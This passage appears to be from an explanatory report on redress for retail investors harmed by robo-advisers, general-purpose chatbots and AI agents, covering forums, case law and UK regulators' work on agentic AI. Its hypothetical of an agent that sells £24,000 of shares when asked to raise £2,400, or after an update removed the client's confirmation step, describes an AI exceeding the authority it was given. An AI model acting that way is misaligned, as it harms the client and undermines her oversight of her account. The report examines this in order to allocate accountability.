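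A client should expect to argue under state law, typically for negligence, breach of contract or breach of fiduciary duty, because the Supreme Court held in *Transamerica v. Lewis* (1979) that clients can't sue for damages under the federal Investment Advisers Act. Under the Act, they can only ask a court to cancel the contract and return what they paid.

Arbitrators can order the parties to exchange documents, though usually fewer than in court. FINRA arbitrators need not explain an award unless both sides ask them to in advance, so even when a client wins, the published award may say nothing about how the software went wrong.

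### Dispute bodies in the European Union

Article 26 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565 requires investment firms to handle complaints promptly and free of charge, keep records of them and publish details of the process. When a firm gives its position on a complaint, it must tell the client about her options, including going to any out-of-court dispute body or bringing a civil claim. The article sets no deadline, though national rules may.

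MiFID II requires member states to set up out-of-court procedures for consumers but leaves the design to each country, so they differ considerably. Ireland's financial ombudsman can make binding decisions, while the mediator at France's market regulator, the AMF, recommends a settlement that either side can refuse. An investor whose robo-adviser is based in another country can use FIN-NET, a network of these bodies, to find the right one.

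A client who is refused human intervention can complain to a data protection authority. If the authority doesn't update her within three months, she can take it to court. She can also seek compensation from the firm in court, but in *Österreichische Post* (2023) the EU's Court of Justice held that a breach of the GDPR isn't enough without actual damage.

The table sets the forums side by side for the retired client's complaint.

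| Forum | What it can see | What she must show | What she can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK ombudsman | Both sides' papers, and anything it requires the firm to produce | The profile was unsuitable or the firm treated her unfairly | Money and an order to put the account right |
| ICO | The firm's account of how it used her data, and its systems if the ICO decides to inspect them | The firm denied her a right under data protection law | An order to comply, but no money |
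| English court | What the parties disclose, which may be little in a small claim | Breach, causation and loss | Damages or an order to comply |
| American arbitration | Documents the parties exchange or the arbitrator orders | Breach of contract or of a duty under state law | Usually money |
| EU dispute body | Mostly written evidence, under national rules | Usually a breach of the suitability rules or the contract | A binding decision or a recommendation, depending on the country |

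### What past cases decided

The Financial Ombudsman Service publishes its final decisions online with the firm's name but not the client's. A client can search them for her robo-adviser's legal name with words such as "risk questionnaire" or "rebalancing". Decisions that compare a client's answers with the resulting portfolio are especially useful, because an ombudsman can make that comparison without examining the algorithm. A complaint based only on poor performance is much weaker.

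An earlier decision doesn't bind the next ombudsman. The published cases are also unrepresentative, since many disputes end when the firm pays or both sides accept the investigator's opinion. A robo-adviser with ten rejected complaints may make few mistakes, or it may settle the strong claims early.

The best-known English court case over an automated mandate is *Tyndaris v MMWWVWM*. MMWWVWM, the client, was the investment company of Samathur Li Kin-kan, a Hong Kong businessman. Tyndaris, an investment manager, traded for it using K1, a system that analysed news and social media to gauge investors' mood and predict the direction of American share futures. K1 sent orders to a broker without a person choosing each trade. The account was worth $2.5 billion, most of it borrowed.

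Trading began in late 2017. On 14 February 2018 the account lost more than $20 million, and Li's company stopped the trading. Tyndaris sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees. The company counterclaimed for about $23 million, alleging that Tyndaris had exaggerated what K1 could do and how thoroughly it had been tested. Tyndaris denied this.

The parties settled before trial, so no judge decided whether K1 was badly designed or whether anyone had misled Li. His company's claim concentrated on what people at Tyndaris had said about K1 before the company signed. It didn't try to prove that K1 had been careless, which would have raised the question of what a careful trading algorithm would have done. A retail client can do the same if, for example, a robo-adviser's website promised that the service takes "all your income" into account.

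In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore court had to consider what counts as knowledge when software makes the trades. In April 2017, a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange led its software to trade with B2C2's at about 250 times the market rate. No person chose the trades. Quoine reversed them the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades were void because B2C2 had known the price was a mistake.

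In 2020 the Court of Appeal held by a majority that what mattered was what the programmer of B2C2's software knew, up to the time of the trades. He had set an extreme price in case the exchange ran short of orders, but the court didn't think he had done so to exploit a mistake. The court held that Quoine had broken its contract by reversing the trades. The reasoning depended on the programs being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. A points table fits that description well, but an AI agent that chooses its own way of doing a task may not, and a court would have more trouble finding one person whose knowledge explained the trade.

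### A chatbot that no financial regulator covers

All these routes need someone to complain about. A person who asks a general-purpose chatbot whether to sell £30,000 of shares, then sells them through a broker that only carries out orders, may find that nobody was responsible for judging whether the sale was suitable. The broker didn't recommend it. *When The Chatbot Becomes The Adviser* (2026), an article by the Gibraltar law firm Hassans, explains why the chatbot's developer may not be answerable either. British regulation depends on the activity, and a financial firm that makes a personal recommendation has duties on suitability, record-keeping and redress. The developer isn't a financial firm and didn't set out to give financial advice, and it is uncertain whether the chatbot's answer was given "by way of business".

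The FCA found that only 40% of consumers recognise that they have no recourse, which is worrying given who uses these tools. According to The Paypers, 80% of less experienced investors aged 18 to 40 have used AI to help with their investments. Mills found that one in five British adults are open to letting AI make decisions for them, with demand strongest in areas that include pensions and investments. Some of the other 60% may never have thought about compensation, let alone expect it, but they are unlikely to take extra care over a risk they haven't noticed.

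The FCA has asked AI providers for clear and consistent disclaimers. A disclaimer may stop someone from selling her shares on a chatbot's suggestion, but it doesn't help her if she has already sold them. It could hurt her claim, because the developer can say it warned her.

In principle, she could still claim under other laws that the developer broke its contract, supplied a faulty digital product or gave negligent advice. *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) describes how the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, and the law firm AWO tested such claims on four realistic scenarios and had difficulty finding any effective legal route to redress. The institute campaigns for new legislation, but its conclusion is plausible for the investor because she would have to prove what the chatbot told her, that relying on it was reasonable and that she would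 otherwise have kept the shares.

A regulated firm is likely to be held responsible for what the chatbot on its own website tells clients. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. The decision has no force in Britain, but a robo-adviser there would struggle to make the same argument, since the FCA already holds firms responsible for their AI systems. A client should save the conversation and complain to the firm as if an employee had written the chatbot's answers.

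Mills didn't recommend bringing general-purpose chatbots under financial regulation now. According to Hassans, he wanted the FCA to examine within three to six months how much people rely on them and what harm may follow. Hassans thinks regulating every such model would be unworkable and would probably make them refuse questions about money. That would be a loss to people who can't afford an adviser. Legal 500 reports that the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs on 13 October 2026 that the regulatory boundary may eventually have to move, but that he regarded this as a question for society and Parliament.

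### An agent from one company and an account at another

Suppose a client connects a technology company's AI agent to her account at a broker. She asks it to raise £2,400 in cash for the year, but it sells £24,000 of shares. Because the broker received a valid-looking order and the technology company never held her money, each can blame the other or the client.

Who should answer depends on what went wrong, and only the records can settle that.

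| What the records show | Who probably has to answer | Where she can go |
|---|---|---|
| She typed £24,000 by mistake | She does, unless the service should have queried it | Complain to the provider, with a weak case |
| She asked for £2,400 and the agent ordered £24,000 | The agent's provider | The ombudsman if the provider is authorised for this activity, otherwise probably court |
| The broker had agreed to a £5,000 limit and ignored it | The broker | The broker's complaints process, then the ombudsman |
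| An update had removed the step in which she confirmed each sale | The provider, and perhaps the broker if it approved the update | Complain to both at once |

The last row is a realistic risk. The Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) points out that an update can change an agent's legal position by giving it new data, letting it take new actions or reducing human oversight. It advises businesses to settle in their contracts who approves such changes, who bears the cost of errors and who can see the records of the user's instructions and the agent's actions. These terms are sensible, but the client isn't a party to the contract and may never see it. She should keep her own copy of her instructions and the permissions she gave.

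A provider that says it only supplies technology may still need authorisation. CNA's *AI agents could trigger financial regulation for tech firms, UK watchdog says* reports that the FCA warned on 24 November 2026 that calling itself a technology provider does not exempt a business whose product includes regulated services. An agent that decides which shares to trade in someone's account looks much like a portfolio manager. If its provider should have been authorised and wasn't, the client probably can't use the ombudsman against it, but the Financial Services and Markets Act may let her recover her money and get compensation in court. She would first have to show that the agent's work was a regulated activity, which is a lot to prove in a dispute over a £24,000 sale.

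The FCA also expects brokers and other firms to prepare for customers' AI agents. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* lists what firms should work out, including how to recognise an agent, what it is allowed to do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. A firm's own interests may conflict with these expectations. Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, notes that a business charging per transaction earns more from an agent that trades day and night.

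A client's AI agent can also make a suitability assessment unreliable. If the agent leaves out a pension when it fills in a robo-adviser's questionnaire, the firm may say that it relied on the client's answers. The client would then have to argue that the omission was obvious, or pursue the agent's provider for supplying bad data.

The arrival of Muse, a personal agent from Meta, made these questions more pressing in Britain. CNA's examples of its tasks are renewing car insurance, chasing refunds and shopping online, none of which is investing. On 16 November 2026, shortly before Muse's British launch, the FCA, the ICO, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the communications regulator Ofcom wrote jointly to ministers about personal AI agents. DRCF (2026), the forum through which the four work together, describes the letter as an update on their joint work and what they expect from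 firms. According to The Legal 500, the regulators want providers to meet the legal requirements before launch and to check later changes against them. The regulators also want financial firms considering working with an agent provider to approach them early.

Regulators have already obtained some changes from Meta. It amended its consumer terms after talks, as the CMA confirmed on 24 November, and agreed to report to the ICO as the product develops. These steps may prevent harm to many users, but neither gives an individual a way to get her money back. In their earlier joint statement of 30 October, the four regulators asked businesses to consider who is accountable and how users obtain redress, which leaves the answer largely to the businesses.

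Disputes become harder to pursue with each company in the chain. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes a DRCF report on consumers and AI, which found that responsibility is harder to establish when several agents are involved. Some respondents wanted traceable logs of what agents do. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that six banks, including NatWest and Bank of America, complained in September that disputes processes for payments leave out some of the companies involved. An investor would face the same problem if she could bring only her broker to the ombudsman but the agent's provider held the log.

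The FCA plans to address part of this with a framework for agentic finance, which it will develop with industry, other regulators and leading AI laboratories. The Paypers lists the framework's four subjects as agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. Delegated authority would matter most in the dispute over £24,000. If the client's permission were recorded in a form both companies could read, such as "sell up to £5,000 a month, and ask me first above £1,000", the broker could reject the order before it reached the market. An ombudsman could also compare the order with the permission without working out why the agent placed it. The FCA hasn't said that the framework will include a right to redress or a single place to complain.

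The ICO's guidance on agents is due in spring 2027. In the meantime, the ICO and the CMA recommend that people start with an agent's most limited mode, check when it needs their approval and find out whether a permission covers one task or continues beyond it (Malcolm, 2026, *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers reminded to meet their data*). For an investment account, that would mean letting the agent read the holdings and propose trades while the client places the orders.
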